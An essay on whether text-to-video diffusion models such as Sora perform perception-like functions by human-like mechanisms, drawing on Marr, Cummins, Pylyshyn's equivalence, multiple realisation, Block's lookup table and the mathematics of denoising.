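# Inferring a Model's Internal Components from Its Capabilities

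## What a text-to-video system does and what is inferred from it

A text-to-video system is a program that produces a short video from a written description. The early ones, a little under ten years ago, animated handwritten digits. *Sora as an AGI World Model?* (Cho, Puspitasari and colleagues, 2024) surveys 97 papers, from those early systems to OpenAI's Sora, and finds that the field needed many components beyond those used in still-image generators.

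Text-to-video systems now produce clips that look enough like camera footage to raise the question of how the systems work internally. In such a clip, a dog trots behind a parked van and comes out the other side with the same markings, or the camera circles a statue and the back comes into view where it should. It is hard to see how a program could produce these clips without tracking depth, motion and objects out of sight, as human vision does.

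People draw two conclusions from what a video generator can do. The functional conclusion is that it performs functions comparable to those of human perception. The structural conclusion is that it performs them by mechanisms comparable to the human ones. A mechanism is the parts of a system, their activities and their organisation, which together produce what the system does. The functional conclusion could be true without the structural one, just as a pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time but have almost nothing in common inside.

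### How the system makes a clip

Most text-to-video systems are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it to produce a video. OpenAI's technical report on Sora, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), describes the general design, but the company did not publish the details of the model or its implementation.

A text-to-video system first passes the prompt through a text encoder, a neural network that splits it into words and word fragments and turns each into a list of numbers. The numbers for a fragment depend on its neighbours, so "bat" gets different numbers beside "cave" than beside "baseball". For Sora, OpenAI trained a captioning model to write detailed descriptions of every video in the training set. It also had its language model, GPT, expand each user's short prompt into a longer, more detailed caption before encoding. A detail in the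 video, such as long shadows when the user typed only "a dog on a beach at sunset", may therefore have come from the language model rather than the video network.

Video is too bulky to work on directly. Five seconds at 24 frames a second and 1280 by 720 pixels comes to about 332 million numbers, because each pixel has three colour values. So the system relies on an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses the video into a much smaller block of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder learns to rebuild the frames from it. Sora's encoder compressed both space and time. OpenAI gave no ratios, but if an encoder shrank height and width eightfold and time fourfold, and kept 16 numbers at each remaining position, it would reduce the 332 million numbers to 6.9 million, a factor of 48.

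The system then cuts the latent into spacetime patches, blocks that each cover a small area of the picture for a moment. If each patch is two positions high, two wide and one deep in time, the five-second clip yields 108,000 patches. Patches serve the same role as word fragments in a language model.

The next component is the denoiser, the network that estimates the clean video from a noisy one. In Sora it is a transformer, the type of network that language models use. Its central operation, attention, lets each patch draw on information from other patches, near or far, earlier or later. In training, engineers compress a real clip, mix in random noise and have the network estimate the clean patches from the noisy ones and the caption's numbers. They adjust the network's weights to reduce the error, and repeat this with an enormous collection of clips. To make a new video, the system fills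 a grid of the right size with pure noise. The denoiser estimates the clean video, the system moves the grid part of the way towards that estimate, and the slightly cleaner grid goes through the denoiser again. After some tens of passes the noise is gone, and the decoder turns the finished latent into frames.

This training gives the network no labels for depth or for which pixels belong to the dog. The error measures only how close the estimated patches are to the real ones. If the network learns to compute depth, it does so because depth helps it estimate the patches.

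A denoiser of this kind also works on the whole clip at once rather than frame by frame, though some other systems generate in time order, a stretch at a time. When the dog goes behind the van in frame 40 and comes out in frame 70, the patches for both moments are in the same grid from the first pass, so each can influence the other. A person watching the street can use only what has already happened. Sora could even extend a clip backwards. OpenAI showed three videos with different openings that all reach the same ending.

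### What human vision has to do

Light reaches the back of the eye as a flat, shifting pattern, but people see solid objects at various distances. Vision scientists divide the processing between the two into several functions, a few of which often come up in arguments about video generators.

Finding edges means picking out the places where brightness or colour changes sharply. This is not trivial, because a sharp change may mark either the border of an object or the edge of its shadow. The visual system then has to group edges and patches of colour into objects, so that a viewer sees a dog behind railings as one animal rather than a row of separate strips.

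Judging depth is harder because infinitely many arrangements of surfaces would produce the same flat image. The visual system relies on cues, such as the slight difference between the two eyes' views, the way near things cover far ones, and how fast things move across the view when the head moves. Motion is also hard to judge, because the image on the retina shifts both when things move and when the viewer does.

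When a ball rolls behind a sofa, people expect it to still exist and to come out at about the right time and place. Psychologists call the first expectation object permanence, and researchers also use the term when writing about video generation.

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist who founded the California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC), told Rutt in *EP 334 Worldviews* that the brain works like a game engine, building a running model of the world out of objects, geometry, colours and sounds. The brain takes shortcuts, such as treating a solid object as moving all at once, when a push actually has to travel through it. Bach also said that when he drives while tired, he stops seeing the car ahead as a car and attends to two blobs of light. If the blobs move apart, the car is getting closer and he brakes. A passenger judging only by his driving would probably conclude that he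 was still seeing the car as an object.

### What OpenAI reported about Sora

OpenAI's Sora report, published on 15 February 2024, described abilities that closely match the list of perceptual functions. As the camera shifted and rotated, people and parts of the scene moved consistently through three-dimensional space. People, animals and objects could persist when they were hidden or left the frame, and a character could keep the same appearance across several shots. Some actions had lasting effects, such as a painter leaving strokes on a canvas or a man leaving bite marks in a burger. OpenAI said that no one had built assumptions about objects or three dimensions into the model, and called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale".

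The report also described failures. Sora got the physics of shattering glass wrong. Food did not always change as someone ate it, so the model could not be relied on to repeat its success with the burger. Long clips became incoherent, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. Even with hidden objects, the report claimed only that the model succeeded "often, though not always".

OpenAI called the evaluation in its report qualitative, and it consists of sample videos with descriptions. Such samples show that a model can do something at least once, which was newsworthy in early 2024, but they don't show how often it fails.

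OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced a successor to Sora that the company described as more physically accurate. It called the 2024 model in many ways "the GPT‑1 moment for video", a reference to OpenAI's first GPT language model. The same page now carries a notice that the product ended on 26 April 2026. Access for software developers was to end on 24 September, according to AIUU (2026), in *Sora API終了はいつ？*, a Japanese guide for Sora's customers, and Gray (2026), in *Sora UK 2026*, described the service in October as closed worldwide. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, attributed the closure to Sora using too much computing power. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports an effort to bring it back, and notes that Google and xAI had continued working on video. AIUU points Sora's former customers to Google's Veo, Kling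 from the Chinese company Kuaishou, and ByteDance's Seedance, which are among the leading systems of late 2026. Both the failures and the successes in the 2024 report are poor evidence about these systems.

### The inference in steps

Written out, the reasoning from good videos to a human-like interior goes like this.

1. The system makes videos that respect depth, occlusion (one thing hiding another) and motion over a very wide range of prompts.
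2. Nothing could do this without performing certain subtasks, such as keeping track of what is in front of what.
3. Those subtasks are comparable to functions of human perception.

From these three premises the functional conclusion follows. The structural conclusion needs one more.

4. Functions this demanding have few feasible mechanisms.

Premise 1 states a capability, which is something a system can reliably do over a stated range of inputs. Testing it means fixing the range of prompts, generating the clips and counting the ones that go wrong. The range needs to be wide, because a system that had merely memorised a thousand clips of dogs passing vans would do well on prompts about dogs and vans. Success on prompts unlike anything in the training set makes memorisation a poor explanation, and without such success premise 2 has little to apply to.

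Premise 2, however, is a claim about what is impossible, so establishing it takes an argument, ideally a proof, that any process with this output must perform the subtask. More good videos will not establish it. A single system that got occlusion right without performing the subtask would refute it, and Bach's tail lights suggest how a system might do that. The subtask is a functional component, which means that a system performs it as part of a larger task, wherever and however it does so internally. The work could therefore be spread across the whole denoiser and over many passes, so premise 2 does not require a depth module.

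Anyone who cares about only one particular system can avoid relying on premise 2 by examining that network directly. Researchers can train a probe, a simple model that reads a quantity such as depth from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, it shows that the information is there. They can also try an intervention, changing that activity to see whether the video changes as predicted, which would show that the network uses the information. Together, these results could support the functional conclusion for that generator even if some other generator worked without the same information.

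A similar argument exists for agents, systems that act to achieve goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites a 2025 result by Richens and colleagues that agents able to complete many different goals must have a model of their world. The result does not directly apply to a text-to-video system, which takes no actions in the scenes it draws, but it is an example of how one can support the premise that a capability requires a particular internal component.

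Premise 3 depends on vision science and on how close two functions must be to count as comparable. Human vision estimates a scene from images, whereas a generator produces images from a description and has no actual scene to get right or wrong. The two seem most comparable partway through denoising, when the network has to estimate what the noise covers in a half-obscured picture. They seem less comparable for hidden objects, because a person has to remember the ball behind the sofa, while a denoiser with the whole clip in its grid may only have to make the earlier and later patches agree. Shared mistakes would be good evidence that the functions are comparable, since two systems that fail on the same scenes are more likely to be doing the same thing than two that only succeed on the same ones.

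Premise 4 depends on the range of mechanisms that could do the job. Theorems might narrow that range, and so might comparisons between separately trained networks, or between networks and brains. Bach proposed a strong version of the idea that the range is narrow in a 2025 talk, summarised in Lifeboat Foundation's *Joscha Bach presents “Machine Consciousness and Beyond”*. His "universality hypothesis" is that different architectures, when optimised for the same task, tend to converge on similar internal causal structures. (Interpretability researchers have a hypothesis of the same name about the features and circuits of neural networks.) According to the summary, Bach also holds that performance is not mechanism, which is why he thinks a Turing test cannot detect consciousness. The two positions are compatible, because if convergence is real, researchers have to examine mechanisms to find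 it, and good output alone cannot reveal it. CIMC's *Foundational White Paper* likewise proposes to evaluate hypotheses about consciousness by building and analysing systems, and not by behavioural proxies alone.

Bach's hypothesis concerns systems that perform the same task, and it is unclear whether a video generator and the brain do. A denoiser learns to remove noise from recorded clips, while evolution and experience shaped human vision for getting around, finding food and recognising other people. Both tasks may amount to modelling the visible world, but that needs an argument. Even if the task is the same and only a few mechanisms can perform it, the generator and the brain may use different ones.

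Neuroscience still offers some support for convergence. Kinne (2025) starts from the finding that artificial networks trained on tasks predict responses in the primate ventral stream, the brain pathway most involved in recognising objects, even though brains and networks differ radically in what they are made of and how they learn. But this finding is about representations, and quite different mechanisms can produce similar ones. Kinne also argues that a shared task cannot explain the match by itself, and looks instead to the pressure to compress information from a changing environment. If that is right, the difficulty of a task is not enough to establish premise 4.

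Much of Bach's interest is in consciousness, and he and Hikari Sorensen have written an essay called *The Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*. According to the outline of his talk of the same name (Lifeboat Foundation, *Joscha Bach delivers “The Machine Consciousness Hypothesis” at Future Day 2026*), the hypothesis is that biological consciousness is best understood as a self-organising algorithm, and that modern computers could recreate the self-organisation that leads to it. Neither claim implies that a video generator already works as human vision does.

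Someone could accept both the functional and structural conclusions and still deny that a video generator experiences anything. The neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block sharply distinguish consciousness from intelligence, and they count performing any function as intelligence. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objects that this makes "intelligence" radically broad, because it then includes every capacity that cognitive science can measure. The structural conclusion would matter more to some theories of consciousness than to others. Legg (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, ranks the theories by the level of description critical to each, from behaviour through computation and causal structure up to the organism in its environment. In Legg's illustrative assessments of current language models, the credence that they have a capacity for consciousness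 ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how one reads the evidence and which theories one trusts.

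## Functional descriptions, mechanistic descriptions and kinds of equivalence

Legg ranks theories by their level of description, and a similar ranking applies to the argument about video generators. Someone who says that a generator does "the same thing" as human vision might mean that it gets the same results, does the same jobs along the way, or does those jobs by the same steps. Good clips are much better evidence for some of these claims than for others.

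The word "function" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. In mathematics, a function is a mapping from inputs to outputs. Squaring, for example, maps 3 to 9 and 4 to 16, and it is the same function whether a person or a calculator works it out. In biology and engineering, a function is the role something has within a larger system, such as the heart's role in circulating blood.

A video generator and human vision have different inputs and outputs, so good clips can't show that they compute the same mapping. The functional conclusion has to be that the generator, in turning noise into a clip, performs a task that also plays a role in human vision, such as working out which of two surfaces is nearer. That task has its own inputs and outputs, so researchers can compare how a person and the generator map one to the other. They can show a person a half-noised frame and ask which surface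 is nearer, then give the denoiser the same frame and try to read the answer from its activity with a probe.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes and how it represents information. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps.

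At the computational level, for example, the task in edge detection is to mark sharp changes in brightness, and the reason to mark them is that they often coincide with the borders of objects.

At the algorithmic level there are several ways to do it. Suppose a row of seven pixels has brightness 10, 10, 10, 50, 90, 90, 90. One procedure subtracts each pixel from the next, which gives 0, 0, 40, 40, 0, 0, and marks an edge where the differences are largest, around the fourth pixel. Marr and his colleague Ellen Hildreth preferred a procedure that takes differences twice. Subtracting each of those six numbers from the next gives 0, 40, 0, −40, 0, and the procedure marks an edge where the values cross from positive to negative, which is again at the fourth pixel. (Marr and Hildreth blurred the image first, so that isolated specks would not count as edges.)

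At the implementation level, a computer does the subtraction in a chip. Many cells in the retina do something close to it by responding to the light in a small central spot minus the light in the ring around it. Marr and Hildreth proposed that cells in the visual cortex then find the crossings.

Either procedure could run on silicon or on neurons, so an edge map in a denoiser's activity would not show which procedure produced it. The functional conclusion is mostly about Marr's computational level, while the structural conclusion must be about the algorithmic level or a fairly abstract description of the hardware, since a graphics chip has no neurons.

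### Breaking a capacity into simpler ones

Marr's levels apply to a task that someone has already picked out. Picking out the tasks inside a larger system requires a different method, and *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) gives the classic account of it. An analyst breaks a capacity of the whole system into simpler capacities and describes how they are organised, so that exercising them in that way amounts to exercising the original capacity. For example, an assembly line can make a car because each station can do its task and the tasks happen in the right order. A worker's function on the line is whatever he does that helps explain how the line makes cars.

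Functions are therefore always relative to an analysis. For example, a part of a system has the function of pumping if it can pump and an adequate explanation of what the system can do relies on its pumping. The heart also makes a thumping noise, but an explanation of how blood carries oxygen round the body doesn't need to mention the noise, so making it is not a function of the heart in that analysis.

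A probe may find depth information in a video generator that the model does not use to generate video, just as the heart makes a thumping noise that does not help it pump blood. Only an intervention can rule this out.

*Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (Weiskopf, 2020) recounts how Cummins later applied his method to vision. After looking at a bright light, a person sees an afterimage, which seems to shrink as they walk towards the wall behind it. Cummins broke this down into the abilities to detect whether an object is present, measure the size of its image on the retina, judge its distance, and compute its apparent size from the image size and the distance. An afterimage two degrees wide looks about 14 centimetres across on a wall four metres away and about 3.5 centimetres across at one metre. The afterimage seems to shrink because its image on the retina stays the same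 size while the visual system treats it as a mark on the approaching wall.

The afterimage analysis does not specify where in the brain any of this happens, or whether each ability has its own location. A functional component need not be a separate, localised part. Cummins's example is a cook who knows nothing about baking but can follow a recipe. Stirring has a function in making the cake, such as keeping the mixture from sticking to the pot, but it is done by the whole cook, who then goes on to do something else. A denoiser could likewise use the same weights for depth, colour and motion.

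Cummins also examined the step from a function to a particular structure. A biologist can't deduce that an animal has a heart because its blood circulates, since surgeons have kept blood moving in living animals with artificial pumps. At best the biologist can deduce that the animal has something that circulates blood. Yet Cummins thinks biologists are right to infer that a plant contains chlorophyll when it photosynthesises, because the best (and only) explanation of photosynthesis requires chlorophyll. The functional conclusion about video generators is like inferring that an animal has something that circulates blood. The structural conclusion is like inferring that it has a heart, which requires reason to think that nothing else is likely to be doing the pumping.

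Cummins did not rule out the structural conclusion. The more an explanation depends on how simple steps fit together, the less it depends on what the system is made of. He thought it plausible that a person and a machine could solve a problem in substantially the same way, but not that a bell and a synthesiser make similar sounds in the same way. Generating video presumably depends far more on this kind of organisation than ringing does, so a shared procedure is possible, but this is not evidence that one exists.

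### Is a functional analysis an explanation?

The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism. Piccinini, announcing the paper in *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, called such analyses "elliptical mechanistic explanations". They leave out some of the structure and become ordinary mechanistic explanations once researchers fill it in. Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, separates three claims in this position: that functional analyses and mechanistic explanations are the same kind of explanation, that functional analysis is a variety of mechanistic explanation, and that a functional analysis is unsatisfactory as it stands.

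One argument for this view is that a functional description may be only a guess. Anyone can draw boxes labelled "find edges" and "judge depth" and join them with arrows. Craver argued that unless the boxes correspond to real parts, we can't distinguish an account of how a system might work from an account of how it does work.

Weiskopf replies that researchers can test a functional analysis without first finding the parts. A psychologist might analyse a child's ability to do long division into abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add. The psychologist can test each ability separately, and may find that the child divides in some other way. Evidence of this kind can turn a guess into a well-supported account, and Weiskopf concludes that such accounts are explanations in their own right. But in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Povich draws on a method that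 combines psychological models with brain scans to argue that Weiskopf's main examples, models of how people recognise objects and sort them into categories, are mechanism sketches.

The disagreement may depend on what someone wants explained. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, discusses a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg, which the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro had used against Piccinini and Craver. Sternberg showed people a list of numbers, then, after a pause, one more number, and asked whether it had been on the list. They took as long to say "yes" as to say "no". If they had stopped searching as soon as they found a match, "yes" should have been faster on average, so Sternberg inferred that they checked the whole list every time. That seems to fully explain why "yes" was no faster than "no", without mentioning any part of the brain. Rumana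 accepts that a purely functional account can be enough to explain a comparison like this, or a general type of behaviour that different mechanisms might produce. She thinks Piccinini and Craver have the better case when someone wants to know everything that made a difference to one individual's behaviour on one occasion.

A purely functional answer could explain why video generators keep a dog's markings the same, but explaining how a particular network did so in a particular clip requires details of that network. On either side's view, the structural conclusion requires those details, or at least the procedure the network used. Two systems with the same functional analysis share at most a sketch of a mechanism, and different mechanisms can fit the same sketch.

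### Same outputs, same procedure

Cognitive scientists call two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. The terms come from Zenon Pylyshyn. As Richardson, Varlet and colleagues explain in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), he required strongly equivalent systems to have the same algorithm and the same functional architecture, meaning the basic operations from which the algorithm is built.

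Two programs can add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 in different ways. One uses a loop, which starts from zero and adds each number in turn. The other uses the formula n(n+1)/2. Both give 5050, but the loop does 100 additions, while the formula takes one addition, one multiplication and one division. For the numbers up to a million, both give 500,000,500,000, but the loop takes a million additions and the formula still takes three operations. Someone could tell the programs apart by timing them, but not by looking at their answers.

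Mistakes can also reveal which procedure was used. A person who adds the numbers one at a time and skips 37 gets 5013, while a person who uses the formula and forgets to halve gets 10,100. Even when a machine runs its program without error, its output near the limits of its storage may reveal which program it is running. Suppose it can store whole numbers only up to 65,535 and starts again from zero after that. For n = 300, the loop gives the correct total of 45,150. The formula first computes 300 × 301 = 90,300, which is too big to store and becomes 24,764. Halving that gives 12,382. On this machine the programs are weakly equivalent for every n up to 255, so someone who tested only that range would not find the difference.

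Some mistakes are less informative because different methods can produce them. When summing the integers from 1 to 100, a loop that stops one number early gives 4950, and so does the formula n(n + 1)/2 with a minus sign in place of the plus.

Timing has limits too, because it depends on what the basic operations are. A machine that can add but not multiply would have to multiply by repeated addition, so the formula would also take more steps as n grew. This is one reason Pylyshyn's standard includes the functional architecture. Sternberg's experiment has a similar problem. His subjects' response times rose in a straight line with the length of the list, which could mean that they checked the numbers one by one, or that they checked them all at once but worked more slowly when there were more. Dawson uses this experiment in *Cognitive Architectures* to show how psychologists can infer different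 processes from the same results. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* goes further, arguing that evidence such as processing times and people's reports of their own thinking can't decide between models unless the states in the models correspond to types of brain state. On that view, finding the procedure also requires studying the brain.

Timing is nearly useless for inferring the internal components of a standard diffusion model, because engineers fix the number of passes and each pass takes about the same computation for a clip of a given size, whether it shows an empty beach or forty dogs. The remaining evidence is the pattern of errors and the network's internal activity.

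Research on language shows that error patterns can reveal differences that accuracy scores miss. Children learning English often say "feeled" for "felt", but they very rarely make the opposite mistake and say "wang" as the past tense of "wing". Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, put the first kind of mistake at 5 to 10 per cent of what children produce and the second at about 0.2 per cent in English. Neural networks had become very accurate at past tenses by then, but in the studies they review, the networks did not make these mistakes in the same proportions as children, so accuracy scores alone would have made them look much more like children than they were.

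A language model called Centaur has prompted a similar argument about adults. Its developers fine-tuned it on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments, and it predicted choices on new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. According to Richardson and colleagues, other researchers found that Centaur often still predicted people's choices when the task instructions were removed or made misleading. People could hardly have made the same choices without the correct instructions, so Centaur was probably using some other regularity in the data.

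In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about the structure of a standard decision task, without training them on it. These models fitted human choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues call treating human-level performance as evidence of human-like mechanisms the "ascription fallacy". If several differently trained models can produce the same fit, the fit is poor evidence for any one account of what happens inside them.

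Richardson and colleagues rename Pylyshyn's strict standard "hard equivalence" and use "strong equivalence" for a looser match on seven features of how a system works on a problem. The features include trying and revising, returning to the same material over time, and answering to other people. These suit working on a mathematical proof much better than watching a ball roll behind a sofa, which doesn't require answering to anyone, so Pylyshyn's original sense of "strong equivalence" remains more useful for perception. Richardson and colleagues consider it unlikely that a transformer trained on text uses the same algorithm as a human brain. If that is also true of video transformers, the structural conclusion can only be that the procedures are similar, not identical.

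### Multiple realisation

When different mechanisms carry out the same function, philosophers call it multiple realisation. The pendulum clock and the quartz watch are an example.

Hilary Putnam used the idea in the 1960s against the theory that each type of mental state is identical to one type of brain state. He reasoned that if mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all feel pain, pain is unlikely to be a single type of brain state, because their nervous systems are very different. Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences. Economists have laws about money, but money can be coins, notes or entries in a ledger, which have little in common physically. If vision can also be produced by many different mechanisms, then premise 4, that functions this demanding have few feasible mechanisms, is doubtful.

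William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that the argument is persuasive because it describes pain coarsely, so that a person and an octopus both count as having it, but describes their brains finely, so that they count as different. Much of the contrast disappears when both are described at the same level of detail. In fine detail, a person's pain probably differs from an octopus's in many ways, and in outline, their nervous systems have a good deal in common. Bechtel and Mundale also pointed out that researchers have learned a great deal about human brains by studying other animals, which would be surprising if similar functions usually had unrelated mechanisms.

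Shapiro added that two mechanisms count as multiple realisations only if the difference between them affects how they perform the function. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design pull corks in the same way, so the change of metal is not multiple realisation. Thomas Polger, who has also written on the subject with Shapiro, argues that although no two human brains are alike, it would be strange to say that every person sees by a different mechanism. The clock and the watch still seem a clear case of multiple realisation, but many of the standard examples need a closer look. How often multiple realisation occurs in networks and neural circuits with the same task is an empirical question.

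The level of detail matters just as much when comparing a denoiser with a brain. They share a mechanism if the description says only that both combine measurements from small areas into estimates about larger ones, but not if it adds that a chip multiplies large matrices while neurons send electrical pulses. The choice of description can therefore make the structural conclusion trivially true or trivially false. The conclusion is worth arguing about only once someone specifies the procedure the two supposedly share, in enough detail that an experiment could show they don't share it.

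If the mechanisms do differ, there is also a practical problem, because findings about one system may not apply to the other. Rumana describes an example from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. The name "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which are both tough and scatter similar green light. According to Kim, a generalisation established for jadeite does not automatically carry over to nephrite, because they are different kinds of thing with different causal powers. Similarly, facts about when human depth perception fails would be an unreliable guide to when a generator will fail, even if both do estimate depth.

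### The lookup table

Systems that get the outputs right without doing the intermediate job at all also threaten the functional conclusion. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes such a machine. Its programmers write down every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. The judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine would converse sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

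Block distinguishes this machine from Martians who behave as people do but process information quite differently. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent. The table is a problem for the functional conclusion, whereas the Martians are a problem for the structural one because they perform the function by other means.

Block also argues that the trick is not limited to typed text. If a creature's eyes pass on pictures made of dots, as a camera does, it can receive only finitely many pictures in a given time, and programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of them. One can imagine a video version, in which a film crew shoots a clip for every possible prompt and the machine looks up the prompt and plays the clip. A dog that passes behind a van would come out with the right markings, although the machine had not tracked depth, motion or anything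 else.

Philosophers have disputed what the table proves about intelligence. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it is unintelligent. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the table could be an "optimised" version of a program that models a mind, with every answer worked out in advance, rather than something written by hand. He thinks the table might then have whatever mental states the program has.

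McDermott also noticed that a plain table would fail on timing. A person can add 347 and 702 faster than they can divide 40,803 by 203, so the table would have to store a delay with each answer. Timing the answers would then not reveal the table either. Whatever one concludes about intelligence, outputs alone do not show that a system performs a particular subtask when it answers.

### Why a real generator is not a table

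The table would be too large to build. Block puts the number of conversations at around 10¹⁵⁰⁰, more than the number of particles in the universe, but argues that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence means. The same argument can't support the suspicion that an actual video generator is a table, because an actual generator has to fit on real hardware.

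If each word of a 20-word prompt comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible prompts. The larger version of Wan 2.1, an openly available video model that Alibaba released in 2025, has 14 billion parameters, which take up 28 gigabytes at two bytes each. That space could hold 28,000 finished clips compressed to one megabyte each.

Most strings of 20 words are nonsense, so the table would need fewer than 10⁸⁰ entries. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of that length, and then supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A table of 10¹⁵ prompts would still have about 70,000 entries for every parameter in Wan 2.1.

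Nobody can test a generator on 10¹⁵ prompts, but a random sample is enough to rule out a lookup table. If a table covered half of all the prompts in some range, far more than a real one could, the chance that it had an entry for every one of 100 randomly drawn prompts would be one in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. A real generator gets some prompts wrong, but a table of 28,000 clips would have no clip for practically all of them.

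This argument combines a capability with a fact about the system's interior: how much it can store. Block makes much the same point against a suggestion, based on work by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, that intelligence is sensible behaviour by a system that avoids an explosion in the computation it needs. He says that anyone who adds the condition about computation has conceded that what happens inside the system matters. Needing an internal fact is a minor problem for video generators, since their number of parameters is often public.

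A model too small to hold a table of answers could still use a patchwork of local rules, because one rule can cover any number of cases. A table needs a separate entry for every combination, so 100 animals, 100 actions and 100 settings require a million entries. If separate rules can handle the animals, the actions and the settings, 300 rules will cover the same million prompts. Block suggested that a more practical version of his machine might combine a small set of stored conversations with a bag of tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s. That program, about two hundred lines of code, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with a stock question.

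Kodner and colleagues found that a shortcut of this kind would pass a widely used test of grammar. The test is meant to measure whether a language model can match a verb to its subject when other words come between them, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes." In two-thirds of the sentences, nothing came between the subject and the verb, and in the rest the subject was always the leftmost noun. A model that made the verb agree with the leftmost noun would get a perfect score without using the sentence's structure.

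A video model might use similar rules. It could keep each bit of texture moving as it was a moment ago, continue whichever surface has an unbroken outline where two meet, and make whatever comes out from behind an edge match whatever went in. Together, these rules could show the dog passing the van with the dog's markings intact, even if nothing in the network represented a dog or its distance from the camera. The rules would use very few of the model's 14 billion parameters.

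Whether such a patchwork would be performing the subtask is partly a matter of definition. If its rules correctly determined which surfaces were in front of which in every arrangement, it would be odd to deny that together they were doing the job, since a functional component can be spread across a whole system. A patchwork that worked only in familiar scenes would be a real counterexample. But we can't assume that a patchwork would work well enough. McDermott complains that Block's table has encouraged people to believe that programmers can always fake intelligence with a few tricks. Block's argument doesn't support that belief, because it depends on the table being exhaustive. Someone who thinks a video generator is a patchwork still has to explain how a manageable set of rules could cover the range of prompts on which the generator succeeds.

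A practical way to tell whether a system is using a shortcut or doing the real job is to test it on cases where the two give different answers. A rule that matches the verb to the leftmost noun fails on "During the storms the senator sleeps", because "storms" is plural and the verb is singular. For video, a prompt might send two differently marked dogs behind a van from opposite ends and have both turn back. A rule that kept everything moving as before would bring each dog out at the far end, while a system that tracked the dogs and followed the prompt would bring each one out where it went in.

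## Whether generating video requires perceptual functions

Perception and video generation are opposite processes, so a model could be good at one without being good at the other. This objection is more basic than the one about a patchwork of local rules.

A video game engine can generate video of a dog but could not find the dog in a photograph. The engine starts with a list of objects and their positions. For each pixel, it draws the nearest surface along that line of sight, so a dog behind a van stays hidden. It keeps track of what is in front of what, as premise 2 requires, but it gets the distances from its list, while human vision has to estimate them from an image. Premise 3, that the subtasks are comparable to functions of human perception, is therefore doubtful for a game engine.

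A diffusion model has no such list. Its denoiser receives a noisy video and a caption, which contains very little information about where any surface is.

### What removing noise requires

During training, the denoiser's task is much closer to perception than the objection suggests. The network receives a real recording degraded by noise, and the right answer is the original recording. Someone driving at night in heavy rain similarly has to work out what is there from a degraded image.

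If engineers measure error as the squared difference between the estimate and the clean video, the best possible estimate is the average of all the clean videos that could have produced the noisy one, each weighted by its probability given the noisy one. This average is E[x₀ | xₜ], where x₀ is the clean video and xₜ the noisy one. Some models predict the noise instead, but either estimate can be converted into the other (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026, *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*).

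In the simplest case, the "video" is a single number, x₀, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and xₜ is x₀ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. A given xₜ is e^(2xₜ/s²) times as likely if x₀ is +1 as if it is −1. This ratio gives the probability of each value of x₀, and the average of +1 and −1 weighted by those probabilities is tanh(xₜ/s²), an S-shaped function from −1 to +1.

Suppose the reading is 0.5. If s is 1, the probability that x₀ is +1 is 73 per cent and the best estimate is 0.46. Although x₀ can't be 0.46, this estimate gives an average squared error of 0.79, compared with 1.08 for answering +1. If s is 0.5, the probability of +1 rises to 98 per cent and the best estimate rises to 0.96. To do well, the denoiser therefore has to weigh which of two things is present and allow for how noisy the reading is.

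A larger example shows when estimating a pixel requires evidence from distant pixels. The pixels in a 10 by 10 grid are either all +1 or all −1, with independent noise added to each. The best estimate for every pixel is now tanh of the sum of all the readings divided by s². If the pixels are +1 and the readings average 1, a single pixel gives an estimate of 0.999 at s = 0.5. At s = 5, a 3 by 3 patch gives only 0.35, while the whole grid gives 0.999. At s = 100, even the whole grid gives only 0.01. Distant pixels therefore matter at intermediate noise levels, where the whole grid gives a good estimate but a small patch does not.

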